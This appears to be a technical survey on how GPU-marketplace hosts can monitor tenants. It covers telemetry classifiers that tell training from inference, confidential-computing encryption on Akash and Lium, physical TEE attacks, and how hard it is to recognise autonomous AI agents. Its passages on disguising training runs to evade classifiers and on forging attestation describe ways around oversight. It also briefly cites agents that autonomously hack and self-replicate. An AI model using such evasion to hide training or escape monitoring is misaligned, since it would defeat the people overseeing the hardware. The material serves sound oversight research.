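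Of the three, the update makes training stand out most. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit the update more than arithmetic does, so the GPU draws less power briefly before the next batch begins. A training run with steps of equal size repeats this dip at regular intervals. The load from inference usually depends on when users send requests, so a chatbot's GPU might work hard for three seconds and then sit idle for ten. The contrast is weaker for a job that summarises a million documents one after another, because it runs steadily without waiting for users.

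Memory use also differs between training and inference. In training, it typically climbs during the first step and then levels off, since later steps reuse the same space. That space holds the weights, the intermediate results the backward pass needs, a correction for each weight and, with most methods, running averages of past corrections. The training run that Stoyanov and colleagues froze on an H100 held more than three times as much data as the model's weights. High, steady memory use doesn't prove that a tenant is training, though, because some popular model servers reserve most of the GPU's memory as soon as they start.

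When several GPUs train one model, they combine their corrections at every step, producing bursts of traffic between them. Inference on a very large model also spreads across GPUs, but they exchange data in a different pattern. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier learned to recognise the training bursts on NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, for models of 7 to 70 billion weights. None of their nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier must have detected the bursts indirectly, perhaps through their effect on power or utilisation.

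### The arithmetic, and why a host can't use it directly

Training also takes more arithmetic per *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. In a forward pass, each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N weights does about 2N operations. The backward pass makes two calculations of roughly that size. One finds how the error depends on each layer's input, which is used in the calculations for the layer before it. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's weights. Together they add about 4N operations, for a total of about 6N.

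For a model with 7 billion weights:

- inference takes 2 × 7 billion = 14 billion operations per token
- training takes 6 × 7 billion = 42 billion operations per token

These estimates leave out the comparisons between tokens, which grow with the length of the text. For models that use only part of their weights for each token, N counts only that part. The optimizer update adds little because it happens once per step, not once per token. The ratio is smaller for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. LoRA skips most of the second backward calculation, so it needs about 4N.

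Rahman and Tajdari argue that training uses three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and that the only way to avoid this difference is not to train. They call energy a fundamental constraint and expect it to matter more as classifiers improve.

The comparison holds only for the same number of tokens, so a host would need the token count to use it. If a GPU performs 42 trillion operations in a second with the 7-billion-weight model, it could be training on 1,000 tokens or running inference on 3,000. NVML reports neither the tokens nor the operations, and the host probably doesn't know how many weights the model has either. The tenant's logs might contain the token count, but they would usually also show whether the tenant was training, making the calculation unnecessary.

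Energy use also doesn't closely follow the amount of arithmetic. To write one token for one user, a GPU must read nearly all of the model's weights from memory, about 14 gigabytes in this example at two bytes per weight. In training, each read of the weights serves thousands of tokens. Inference for a single user can therefore use more energy per token than training, even though it needs a third of the arithmetic.

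The power pattern of a single inference job can change within seconds. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power draw of an AMD GPU running Llama 3.1 8B. For the first second, the model processed the prompt, a phase called *prefill* that depends mainly on computing speed. For the next 2.2 seconds, it generated the answer, a phase called *decode* that depends mainly on memory speed. The two phases had very different power patterns, which a single average would have hidden.

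Rahman and Tajdari's measurements support this objection. On an H100, they measured the *arithmetic intensity* (operations per byte moved to or from memory) of 286 set-ups that involved no training. In 101 of them, or 35.3%, it fell within the range for training. Prefill with small language models matched training almost exactly, while decode was well outside the range. The researchers chose these set-ups as difficult cases, so a third of ordinary inference jobs wouldn't necessarily overlap with training. But the overlap is large enough that a classifier has to look at how the readings change over time.

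### Sorting 1,404 runs

Rahman and Tajdari collected their data by running jobs whose type they already knew.

| Type | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | Image classifiers, GPT-2, fine-tuning with LoRA, models of up to 70 billion weights |
| Inference | 352 | Language models from TinyLlama to DeepSeek-V3, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, an idle GPU |

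The runs used nine GPU models, from a laptop RTX 4050 with 6 GB of memory to a data-centre B200 with 192 GB. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours and produced 445,310 sets of readings.

The researchers cut each run into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each window. Most are simple statistics, such as a reading's average, spread and highest value. Others measure how closely a reading resembles the same reading a few seconds earlier, whether power rises and falls at a regular interval, and how long memory takes to level off.

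Rahman and Tajdari then used a *random forest* of 400 decision trees to label each window as training or not. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and the forest combines the trees' results. A simpler method that only adds up weighted features was right 89.8% of the time, so the forest evidently gained a good deal from combinations of readings.

The forest's overall accuracy was 98.2%. It correctly labelled 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training. Shortening the windows to five seconds hardly changed the accuracy. These figures come from runs that weren't used to fit the forest, since all the windows from one run stayed on the same side of the train-test split.

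The 98.2% also covers 421 training runs that the researchers had disguised. Disguising a run lowers detection. For kinds of disguise missing from the forest's training data, its average detection rate ranged from 43% to 100%.

A new window starts every 15 seconds, or 240 an hour. With a 3.06% error rate, an ordinary inference job would set off about seven false alarms an hour if the errors were evenly spread. A host would do better to wait for several suspicious windows in a row, though that helps less if the errors all come from the same few jobs.

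The test runs were also short, averaging under three minutes (about 65 hours across 1,404 runs), whereas a tenant might train for a week and stop now and then to test or save the model. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they tested no inference server with many simultaneous users. That is a serious omission for a marketplace, where such servers are presumably common and their steady load might look more like training than a single conversation does.

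### New jobs and new GPUs

The forest averaged 97.6% when the researchers trained it on all but one of the ordinary workloads and tested it on the one left out. This is probably the best guide to how it would do on an unfamiliar tenant's job.

To test unfamiliar hardware, the researchers trained the forest on eight of the nine GPU models and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each model. It scored 100% on eight of them. On the B200 it scored 99.4% or 99.8%, depending on whether the paper's text or its table is right. The paper doesn't make clear whether these scores include disguised runs. Leaving those runs out could explain why the scores are higher than the overall figure. The forest had presumably been trained on many of the same workloads on the other eight GPUs, so this mainly tested how well it handles new hardware, and much less how well it handles new jobs.

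Forests trained on a single GPU model did worse. One trained on a data-centre GPU was right more than 90% of the time on another data-centre GPU. One trained only on a laptop or gaming card was often right less than half the time on data-centre GPUs, which is no better than guessing between the two possible answers. The researchers don't isolate the cause, but a card with 16 gigabytes of memory can't hold a large model, and its normal power and memory levels are very different from an H100's.

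Rahman and Tajdari call this weak result "not relevant for governance", because a regulator could collect readings from many kinds of GPU. A small host with only an RTX 5080 couldn't do that, but could run a few dozen training and inference jobs, label the readings and build a classifier for that card. It might work well. When the researchers trained and tested on different runs from the same gaming card, accuracy was 99.9% for the RTX 5080 and 97.6% for the RTX 5090. If the host later bought an H100, the old classifier would probably be useless on it. The host couldn't easily train a new one on tenants' jobs, because they arrive without labels.

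The host could avoid most of this work by using the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari have released. In the ninth-GPU test, it scored 100% on all three consumer GPUs. But the study didn't include any AMD GPUs, or the RTX 3090 and 4090, two popular cards for running AI at home, so a careful host would first try the classifier on a few jobs of their own.

### Measuring electricity from outside

Software on the machine reports the NVML figures, so whoever controls the machine can falsify them. This is a problem for a government inspector who doesn't trust the host, but much less of one for a host watching a tenant, because the host runs the operating system and an ordinary container can't change what the host reads. An external power meter can still add detail, and it would keep working if hardware encryption made some of the GPU's own readings unavailable.

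The cheapest way to measure power is with a smart plug. Rahman and Tajdari connected one to their RTX 5080 desktop during 49 workloads and compared its readings with NVML's. For ordinary jobs, each extra watt NVML reported for the GPU added about 0.97 watts at the wall, on top of roughly 76 watts for the rest of the computer. Individual readings typically differed from this relationship by 38 watts, so the plug would show when a job started or stopped but could miss small changes. The plug also measures the whole machine, including CPU work that NVML doesn't cover, and on a machine with several tenants it would add all of their jobs together.

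Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the cables that supply one H200. The probe took 10 million samples a second, compared with one a second for NVML. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. A classifier similar to Rahman and Tajdari's sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on.

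Most of the useful signal was below about 20 kHz, and accuracy barely fell when the researchers kept only one sample in 256. A host could therefore use a slower probe, but one as slow as NVML would miss the dip at each optimizer update.

This test favoured the classifier because every training recording contained at least one complete update. Where a run processed several small batches before each update, the researchers chose the number of batches so that a full cycle fit into five seconds. A real run might take 30 seconds per step, and most five-second recordings of it would miss the clearest sign of training, so a host would have to record for longer.

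*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a system that learned only the work the GPU's operator had declared, rather than what training looks like, and flagged anything else. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling, with one small model of 168 million weights on one H200. The system raised an alarm when at least three of five successive windows of readings did not match the declared work. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work and caught all 188 scored episodes of undeclared training, typically within three seconds.

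The method depends on a complete sample of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the sample, the alarm was on 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. A marketplace host has no such sample, because a tenant who rents a plain Ubuntu container declares almost nothing and may change jobs several times a day. Nearly everything would count as unfamiliar. The method is far better suited to a company that has promised to run one particular model on its own GPUs than to a stranger's rental.

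### What other GPU measurements are for

More detailed readings exist, but collecting them takes more resources. sept-usc's *Wave*, the published code for a 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues, checks a claim about a model's size using Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for studying in detail what a program does on a GPU. A customer paying for a large model, for example, might want evidence that the provider isn't running a smaller one.

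How much arithmetic a GPU does and how many bytes it loads depend on the number and width of the model's layers. Wave measures both, then searches for a model smaller than the claimed minimum that would produce the same measurements. If it finds one, the claim is in doubt. Wave's code includes tests on an RTX 4090, an RTX 5080 and an H100, with the claimed minimum set 25% below or 25% above the model's real size.

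Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave is 87% to 93% accurate and slows jobs by 1,200% to 5,300%. At those rates, a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. A provider could still run a brief check, since the tests of minimum size need only two generated tokens. But a tenant would soon complain if the host left Wave running on their job. Wave also assumes that the job is inference, so it doesn't determine whether a GPU is training.

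Jain and colleagues designed Minos to save electricity without slowing programs too much. They grouped jobs by how often a GPU's power came close to or exceeded its rated limit, and measured how much each job depended on computing speed and on memory speed. Using 18 programs, including simulations, graph analysis and AI, they could predict how a new job would respond to a lower clock speed, with average errors of 4% for power and 3% for performance.

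Minos puts programs from unrelated fields in the same groups, which is useful evidence against reading too much into power draw. Two jobs can stress a GPU in the same way and have nothing else in common. One of the programs, a materials simulation called LSMS, uses the GPU for only part of its calculation. The GPU is close to idle for long stretches while the CPU works, then exceeds its rated power in a short burst. A host who saw only the power readings could attribute that pattern to many other programs.

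In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) considered an outsider who trusts neither the host nor the GPU and so can't rely on any reading. The outsider sends the GPU puzzles at intervals and times the answers. Some puzzles need a lot of parallel work, while others need a long chain of calculations that can't be done in parallel. Another kind requires the GPU to keep a block of random data in its own memory, and the answer arrives late if the data has moved elsewhere.

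A GPU that is busy with other work takes longer to answer puzzles. On an NVIDIA T4, a small language model using about 2 gigabytes of memory delayed the answers somewhat, and a larger one using about 9 gigabytes delayed them more. Both models were running inference, so the delays indicate how busy the GPU was, not what kind of work it was doing. A host has little use for this method because NVML provides the same information directly. It would suit a regulator, or possibly a marketplace that suspected a host of selling the same GPU twice.

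### No category for agents

None of these studies has a category for AI agents. A host who used their methods on a self-hosted agent would learn something else about the workload, but not that it was an agent.

| Study | What it distinguishes | Likely result for a self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Training, inference, other | Inference |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Training, inference, non-AI work | Inference, or non-AI work during long pauses |
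| Kimpson | Declared and undeclared work | Depends on what the tenant declared |
| sept-usc's Wave | Models above or below a claimed size | A verdict on the model's size |
| Jain and colleagues | Groups of jobs with similar demands on the GPU | A group that may include unrelated programs |
| Monfared and colleagues | Busier and less busy GPUs | Busy whenever the model is working |

The omission makes sense for research on training rules, because a regulator looking for large training runs can put a chatbot and an agent in the same class. Neither changes the model's weights.

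A self-hosted agent might produce a recognisable pattern of GPU use, because the GPU is idle while the agent runs a tool on the CPU. But the GPU can also be idle while a person reads an answer and types the next question, and it might show no gaps if the agent shares its model with other users. To test whether a classifier could tell these cases apart, researchers would have to record GPU activity for each and label which recordings came from agents.

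An agent that calls its model through an API would probably leave the GPU idle, which falls under "other" in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, along with rendering and cryptocurrency mining. If the agent then started a training run on that GPU, the readings would change to those of training, just as they would if a person had started it.

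## What hardware encryption hides from the host

Disk encryption leaves a running job's memory readable to root. With *confidential computing*, the job runs in a virtual machine, and the processor encrypts everything that machine writes to memory, using a key the host's operating system never receives. Root can still copy the memory but can't read what it contains.

AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Both exist only on server processors. The protected area is often called a *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, and Akash's setting for it is named after that term.

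### From one setting to an encrypted machine

Akash plans new features in numbered proposals. AEP-65, the May 2025 draft that proposed small encrypted virtual machines, also considered full ones. These would isolate tenants best, but Akash Network expected them to run more slowly, to be hard to manage with Kubernetes, and to leave tenants maintaining whole machine images. AEP-83, completed in July 2026, specifies how the small ones work:

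1. The tenant adds a field called "tee" to the order file and sets it to "cpu" or "cpu-gpu".
2. Hosts that advertise the right hardware bid.
3. After the lease begins, the host's software checks whether the machine has an AMD or Intel processor. It then selects the matching version of Kata Containers, an open-source system that runs each Kubernetes pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel.
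4. If the tenant chose "cpu-gpu", the host machine hands a whole physical GPU to the virtual machine as it starts.
5. The virtual machine downloads the tenant's image and unpacks it in encrypted memory.
6. The host's software adds a second container, the *attestation sidecar*, which the tenant can ask for evidence that the protection is real.

A tenant who requests a GPU but sets the field to "cpu" gets an encrypted virtual machine with an unprotected GPU. With "cpu-gpu", the GPU runs in NVIDIA's confidential mode, which encrypts all data sent between the processor and the GPU. The GPU doesn't encrypt its own memory. According to Akash Network, this memory counts as physically secure because it is in the same package as the GPU chip.

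None of these steps checks who the tenant is or what the job is for. Osuri lists autonomous agents that handle clients' personal data among the jobs that could benefit from the option. It would also protect a student's homework or a fraudster's files.

The host machine never unpacks the image. Akash Network's tenant guide, *Confidential Compute*, mentions a side effect of this. Many images name the user that runs the program, and the host's container software normally looks up that name in a file inside the image. In an encrypted job it can't read the file, so the container fails to start unless the image gives the user as a number.

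Files the job writes also stay in the virtual machine's memory. Osuri's sample order requests 20 gigabytes of disk, but the encrypted container is limited to the 16 gigabytes of memory in the same order. The host's disk has no writable layer for the operator to browse, and presumably nothing is left there when the virtual machine stops.

### What the host loses and keeps

The table compares an ordinary Akash container with one that uses "cpu-gpu", assuming the protection is on and intact.

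| What the host could see | Ordinary container | Encrypted virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest and environment variables | Yes | Yes, because they pass through the host's software |
| Image | A full copy on the host's disk | No copy, but the host can download the same public image |
| Processes | Every command | Only the program that runs the virtual machine, unless the host can open a shell |
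| Files | Yes | No, unless the host can open a shell |
| Logs | Yes | Probably yes |
| Process and GPU memory | Yes | No |
| GPU readings through NVML | Yes | No |
| Network metadata | Yes | Yes |
| Power at the wall | Yes | Yes |
| Start, end and length of the job | Yes | Yes |

The image gets little protection on Akash for now, because encrypted jobs can use only public images. A tenant with private code or weights has to bring them in after the virtual machine starts.

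The manifest is a bigger problem. NVIDIA warns in its reference design for encrypted containers that environment variables supplied through Kubernetes can be manipulated unless the tenant sends them as sealed secrets. A host could therefore change a setting as well as read it. One such setting might be the address of the model service an API-backed agent uses. If the host replaced it with a relay's address, the agent would send its prompts and API key to the relay, and memory encryption wouldn't prevent this.

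Hardware encryption defeats tools like AgentSight that copy requests before a program encrypts them, at least when the host runs the tools from outside the encrypted environment. Run that way, the tools only work if the tenant's program uses the host's kernel, and with hardware encryption it uses a different one. The traffic still leaves through the host's network card, so the host can still fingerprint it by packet size and timing.

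The host can still read anything the job sends unencrypted over the host's network. Osuri's demonstration sends a question to the encrypted model over plain HTTP. Osuri correctly points out that the prompt and answer were hidden from the machine's operator while in memory, but both also crossed the host's network, apparently in readable form. A tenant who copied the example would need to add an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.

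The host also keeps control of whether the job runs. Red Hat's *How to debug confidential containers securely* (2025) explains that encrypted containers are meant to stop an administrator from reading the data inside a pod, not from starting or stopping it.

### Shells and logs

Kubernetes administrators can normally open a shell in any container with one command. Memory encryption alone doesn't block this. The command goes to the *Kata agent*, a program inside the virtual machine that starts containers and carries out other requests from the host. If the Kata agent accepts the request, the administrator gets a shell inside the encrypted machine and can read its files and inspect its processes much as the tenant can.

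An *agent policy* prevents this by listing the requests that the Kata agent may accept. Confidential Containers' *Init-Data*, a guide from the open-source project behind much of this software, gives an example policy that allows only one exact image and blocks every command except "whoami", which prints the current user's name.

Without such a policy, the defaults can be permissive. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* tells users not to keep the permissive default in production and, at a minimum, to disable the request that opens a shell. Its sample policy also stops administrators from reading the container's output. In a planning document for its product, Red Hat calls the allow-everything default "a significant risk" because users might leave shell access on by accident, and plans to replace it with a restrictive one.

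Akash's specification and its guides for tenants and hosts don't mention an agent policy, and the order file has no field for one. The host installs standard Kata software, so it may well be able to open a shell in an encrypted container. The guides don't settle this, so a tenant with secrets to protect should ask before relying on the encryption.

The evidence that hosts can read logs is stronger. Kata Containers includes a sample GPU job for an encrypted virtual machine, with no agent policy attached, and the ordinary Kubernetes log command reads the job's output from outside the machine. Akash Network's set-up guide for hosts, *Confidential Compute (TEE) Support*, uses the same command to read the sidecar's logs when something goes wrong. If an AI agent prints its prompts as it works, the host could probably read them.

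### GPU and power readings

The host loses access to NVML once it hands over the GPU. NVML works through NVIDIA's driver, and Akash tells hosts not to install that driver on machines for encrypted jobs. The host instead attaches the GPU to vfio-pci, a generic driver which passes devices to virtual machines. NVIDIA's driver and the nvidia-smi tool run inside the encrypted virtual machine, where the tenant can use them.

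According to NVIDIA's software list, ordinary GPU machines get the company's driver manager and data-centre monitoring program, and confidential ones get neither. The host therefore loses the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used to separate training from inference. Confidential mode also turns off the GPU's performance counters, which more detailed tools rely on.

Power is much harder to hide. Many servers have a *management controller*, a small separate computer on the motherboard that runs independently of the main operating system. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* documentation covers using it to collect power readings for the whole machine and for individual GPUs on systems such as the DGX H100, but not whether confidential mode changes those readings. Even if confidential mode does change them, the host could still measure power with a smart plug or a current probe like Gargiulo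 and Kulp's, and encrypting memory shouldn't alter the power pattern much.

### Why encryption needs attestation

A tenant who asks for encryption cannot tell from the job's behaviour whether the host provided it, because a program such as Ollama would respond to prompts the same way in an ordinary container.

The marketplace's matching is also weak evidence that a machine has hardware encryption. According to the specification, the host's software detects the hardware and advertises it automatically. But in the set-up guide, hosts type the advertised setting into a configuration file and label each machine as AMD or Intel by hand. A dishonest host could presumably do both on a machine without encryption, then use altered software to start the job as an ordinary container.

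Attestation is the check against this. NVIDIA's *Attestation* defines it as cryptographic proof of the protected machine's state, given to a remote verifier before that verifier releases any secrets. On Akash, the tenant sends the host a random 64-byte number. The host's software passes it to the sidecar, which asks the processor for a signed report that includes the number. The tenant can tell from the number that the report is new, so the host can't replay an old one.

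The tenant then has to check that the report's signature traces back to AMD or Intel, that the random number matches, and that the *measurement* equals a known good value. A measurement is a hash of what was in the virtual machine's memory when it started. If the tenant skips the measurement check, a host could start a genuine encrypted machine containing software that sends everything to the host.

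The GPU must produce its own report, because the processor's report doesn't cover it. The tenant can send the GPU's report to NVIDIA's checking service or compare it with NVIDIA's published values. The tenant should also check the GPU's mode, because NVIDIA's "devtools" mode encrypts data but leaves the performance counters on. Akash requires hosts to use the full mode.

Akash collects this evidence but leaves the checking to the tenant, so a tenant who just sets the field and sees a running job is still trusting the host. According to the set-up guide, the command-line tool confirms the random number but doesn't currently check the signature, the certificates or the measurement. Akash tells tenants to compare the measurement with the expected value but doesn't publish one in its specification or guides. Osuri writes that the sample deployment performs no attestation and that better tools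 are on the way.

Attestation is more useful when the tenant withholds secrets until the machine passes. For example, a company that wants to run a private model on a stranger's machine can upload the weights encrypted and keep the key on its own server. The virtual machine starts, sends its attestation reports to that server, and receives the key only if they pass. It then decrypts the weights in encrypted memory, so the host's root user can't take the key from memory as it could with ordinary disk encryption. NVIDIA's design uses an open-source key server called Trustee, which by default refuses any machine that hasn't presented valid evidence. Akash's specification doesn't include a key server, so the tenant would have to supply one.

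### The host's container inside the tenant's machine

Akash's attestation sidecar runs as a privileged container because it needs direct access to the processor's attestation device. It runs inside the tenant's virtual machine, on the same kernel as the tenant's program.

Akash Network argues that this risk is limited because the privileges apply only inside the virtual machine, not on the host machine. That limit protects the host, but the tenant's secrets are inside the virtual machine, and the host chooses which sidecar runs there. Following the set-up guide, the host enters the address of the sidecar's image and, optionally, its version. A modified sidecar might be able to read the tenant's memory from inside the virtual machine, just as root on an ordinary host machine can read a container's memory.

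A modified sidecar couldn't forge the processor's signature, but it could deliver a genuine report while copying the tenant's data. To rule this out, the report has to cover more than the virtual machine's starting state.

| Part of the encrypted machine | How a tenant could verify it |
|---|---|
| Kernel, start-up files and kernel settings | The processor measures them when the virtual machine starts |
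| Agent policy | A hash of it goes into a separate field of the signed report |
| Sidecar's image and tenant's image | The policy lists their exact digests |
| GPU's firmware and mode | The GPU's own signed report |
| Environment variables | The tenant sends important ones as sealed secrets after attestation |

Edgeless Systems, a company that makes software for encrypted containers, describes the first two rows. The third follows because the virtual machine downloads both images after it starts, so they can't be in the starting measurement. Only a policy that lists their digests can tie them to the report. Akash's documents don't describe such a policy, so the tenant has no documented way to verify the sidecar.

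NVIDIA's software checks the GPU before the tenant's container starts. If the check fails, the container still runs, but programs that use the GPU get an error. Kata Containers documents a kernel setting, useful for testing, that marks the GPU as ready without attestation. A tenant who didn't compare the measurement could miss that a host had used the setting.

Tenants can also protect themselves by turning the sidecar off and running the checks from their own container, using tools from AMD, Intel or NVIDIA. Akash also offers an option that ties the report to the connection's encryption key, which stops a dishonest host from passing along a report from a different, properly protected machine. This option is off in the default request, but Akash recommends turning it on for real use.

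### Lium's encrypted machines

The measured software includes more of the marketplace's own programs on Lium than on Akash. Lium's current guide for hosts, *Confidential Virtual Machine (CVM)*, has the host create one encrypted Intel TDX machine and run Lium's hosting program inside it. That program starts tenants' containers within the same machine. On Akash, the software that receives the manifest runs outside the encrypted machine. A Lium host may therefore see less of a tenant's settings, although the guide doesn't state this directly.

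Lium's check includes the hash of a configuration file that contains the hosting program's digest. Lium publishes the expected hash, and the network's *validators*, computers that check hosts' machines, reject any machine whose hash differs. Tenants see the result as a label on the machine and don't have to read a report themselves, but they are then trusting Lium's check and software.

An earlier version of Lium's guide described a dashboard where hosts could read real-time logs from inside the encrypted machine. According to the current version, production machines no longer have this dashboard. A host can still turn on live logs for a test machine, but doing so changes the hash, and the validators reject the machine. The earlier version also states that hosts get no shell and that Lium forbids them from accessing a rental on any machine, encrypted or not.

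Lium's machines also have an encrypted data disk. The disk's key comes from a program on the host machine that runs in SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. If the host deletes the virtual machine's folder, nobody can recover the data.

### Slower transfers and links between GPUs

Encryption slows computation slightly and data transfers to the GPU much more. Akash estimates a performance overhead of 1% to 5% for encrypted memory, plus some GPU overhead that depends on the job. On NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200), the processor encrypts each piece of data and puts it in an unprotected area of memory, and the GPU then collects and decrypts it. This limits transfers to about 4 gigabytes a second.

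At that speed, a 16-gigabyte model takes at least four seconds to load and a 60-gigabyte one at least 15. Osuri notes that the limit mostly delays loading and barely slows inference, because the weights then stay on the GPU. A job that constantly swaps data between CPU and GPU memory would run much more slowly. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs can avoid the limit by encrypting in hardware, but only with a CPU that supports it.

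Hopper GPUs also don't encrypt the data they send each other over NVLink. But according to Lium's earlier guide, the only Hopper mode that allows several GPUs in one encrypted machine gives that machine every GPU and NVLink switch on the board. No other tenant shares the link and the host's software can't access the switches, so a host would presumably have to tap the circuit board to read the data. Blackwell GPUs do encrypt NVLink traffic, but Lium hasn't yet verified encrypted machines with several of them.

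### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat memory encryption using cheap equipment and physical access to the machine. All three use a device placed between the processor and its memory chips.

Battering RAM, from researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device that cost about $50 to read protected data on Intel machines with SGX. On AMD machines, the device undermined SEV-SNP's attestation, so that a tampered virtual machine could pass as genuine. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, used equipment that cost under $1,000 to extract the key that an Intel machine uses to sign its SGX attestation reports. Both attacks worked on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory used by AMD's Milan processors, the oldest that Akash accepts.

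TEE.fail, from largely the same team as WireTap, extended this to DDR5, the memory in current servers, also for under $1,000. On AMD machines with SEV-SNP, the researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL running inside the virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key. On Intel machines with TDX, they extracted attestation keys and showed that these could also undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. The Intel result is the most worrying for tenants, because a host with a stolen attestation key could produce validly signed false reports for a machine with no protection.

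Intel and AMD responded that their products do not promise to prevent attacks of this kind, and neither planned a fix. NVIDIA also puts most physical attacks out of scope and says the machines should be in physically secure data centres. That condition is reasonable for a large cloud company, whose administrators mostly work remotely, but it fits a GPU marketplace badly because an independent host may own the building, have root access and have unlimited time alone with the machine.

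Osuri claims in the launch post that the encryption keeps data from anyone with physical access to the machine, and Lium makes a similar claim in its earlier guide. The 2025 results contradict both. The encryption still helps, because a host who could once read a tenant's files with a single command would now need special hardware, considerable skill and a willingness to open up a very expensive server. This makes casual snooping much less likely, but a determined host who expects to find something valuable is still a threat. For data that valuable, a certified data centre with cameras and several staff is worth having in addition to encryption.

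### How many machines offer it

Most marketplace machines can't offer encrypted GPU jobs. Akash Network's *Confidential Compute Hardware* requires a Hopper or Blackwell GPU and either an AMD EPYC processor (Milan or later) or an Intel Xeon (Sapphire Rapids or later). Lium's earlier guide rules out consumer cards such as the RTX series, so someone renting out a gaming PC at home can't provide this protection.

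A note in AEP-83, last updated in June 2026, lists an unsolved problem that kept NVIDIA's standard Kubernetes software from supporting confidential GPUs on Intel machines. Unless somebody has fixed it since, "cpu-gpu" jobs on Akash probably need hosts with AMD processors. NVIDIA also requires every GPU in a machine to be in confidential mode, so a host can't encrypt two GPUs in an eight-GPU machine and rent out the other six unencrypted.

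Neither Akash nor Lium says in its guides how many encrypted machines it has. Osuri says Akash's capacity is in its early stages and warns that a tenant might receive no bids. Akash hosts advertise encryption in a public attribute, so anyone could count them on a given day, but the count would include hosts whose claims nobody had checked.

Lium pays a host for an unrented machine with eight H200, B200 or B300 GPUs only if the machine supports hardware encryption, detailed GPU profiling or renting out its GPUs separately. A host can collect the payment without offering encryption, so the incentive may add fewer encrypted machines than it appears to. Targon's *Intel TDX Hopper GPU Setup* gives instructions for hosts on another marketplace, with similar hardware requirements.

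## Whether a host could tell an autonomous agent from other jobs

To recognise an autonomous agent, a host has to determine whether the GPU is training a model or running a finished one, whether an AI agent is running in the container, and whether any person directs that agent or is responsible for it.

An agent can start a training run, so a host that sees a GPU training a model can't rule out that an agent is in charge. A container full of an agent's files may belong to a company whose engineers check every change, so the files alone don't show that the agent is autonomous.

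| Question | Most useful evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training or inference? | GPU and power readings over time, and whether weights files change | What the model's output is for |
| Is an agent running? | Known agent programs, prompts that list tools, and model replies followed by matching commands | Who assigned the work and who checks it |
| Does a person direct it? | Recent instructions, or confirmation from someone outside the machine | Whether the person is real, and still paying attention |

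Telling training from inference is the easiest of these, at least for an honest tenant. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 90% of the training in 15 of the 20 kinds of disguise they tried. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed small LoRA updates into long stretches of ordinary inference. Gargiulo and Kulp note that this slows the training, so a tenant with nothing to hide has no reason to do it.

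The hardware a tenant rents is weak evidence of whether the job is an agent. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran self-hosted agents on Qwen models with 27 billion and 35 billion weights, using one 80-gigabyte A100. A model with 122 billion weights needed two H100s. Many fine-tuning jobs and chatbots need the same machines, and an API-backed agent doesn't need a GPU.

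### How agents use processors and memory

A coding agent's workload has a recognisable pattern. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on programming tasks 144 times, each time in a separate Linux container, and recorded processor and memory use every second. The agent called Claude Haiku 4.5 through an API in 33 runs and used GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU in the other 111.

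While the agent waited for its model, the container used about 185 megabytes of memory. When the agent ran tests or installed software, memory use typically jumped to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, then fell back within a second or two. In the most extreme task, peak memory use was 15.4 times the average. The researchers give typical peak-to-average ratios of about 1.5 for short cloud functions and 2 to 3 for long-running web services.

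With Haiku, tool calls took up 28.5% of the time, but 98.5% of the memory bursts above 300 megabytes happened during them. The link was much weaker with the local model, where tool calls took up 35.8% of the time and contained 67.3% of the bursts. A host therefore shouldn't expect bursts to coincide with tool calls as often for a self-hosted agent as for an API-backed one.

A host could record the same memory readings from outside the container, but the researchers also had a log of when each tool call began and ended. Without that log, the host would see only bursts of memory use. Test programs and software installers cause most of these bursts, and a programmer or an automatic build system runs the same programs. The study uses figures from earlier research to compare agents with cloud functions, web services and batch jobs, but it doesn't compare them with a person working on the same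 code, which is the comparison a host would need most.

In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. This looked distinctive, but programmers also do it when a test keeps failing. The agents were also not very consistent. One task, repeated three times, took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and ended with a different solution each time.

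Agents that do other kinds of work use a machine very differently. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) ran agents that called Gemini 3 Flash through an API and measured the containers in which the agents' tools ran.

| Agent's task | Average processor use | Average memory | Share of time spent running local tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a stored collection of documents | 86% | Up to 98 GB | 62% |
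| Searching the web | 14% | About 13 GB | 10.5% |
| Coding | 22% | 2 to 73 MB | 39% |

The coding figure is below the 185 megabytes in *AgentCgroup* because Choi and colleagues left out the memory the agent program itself used. They didn't measure GPU use, since the model ran on Google's machines.

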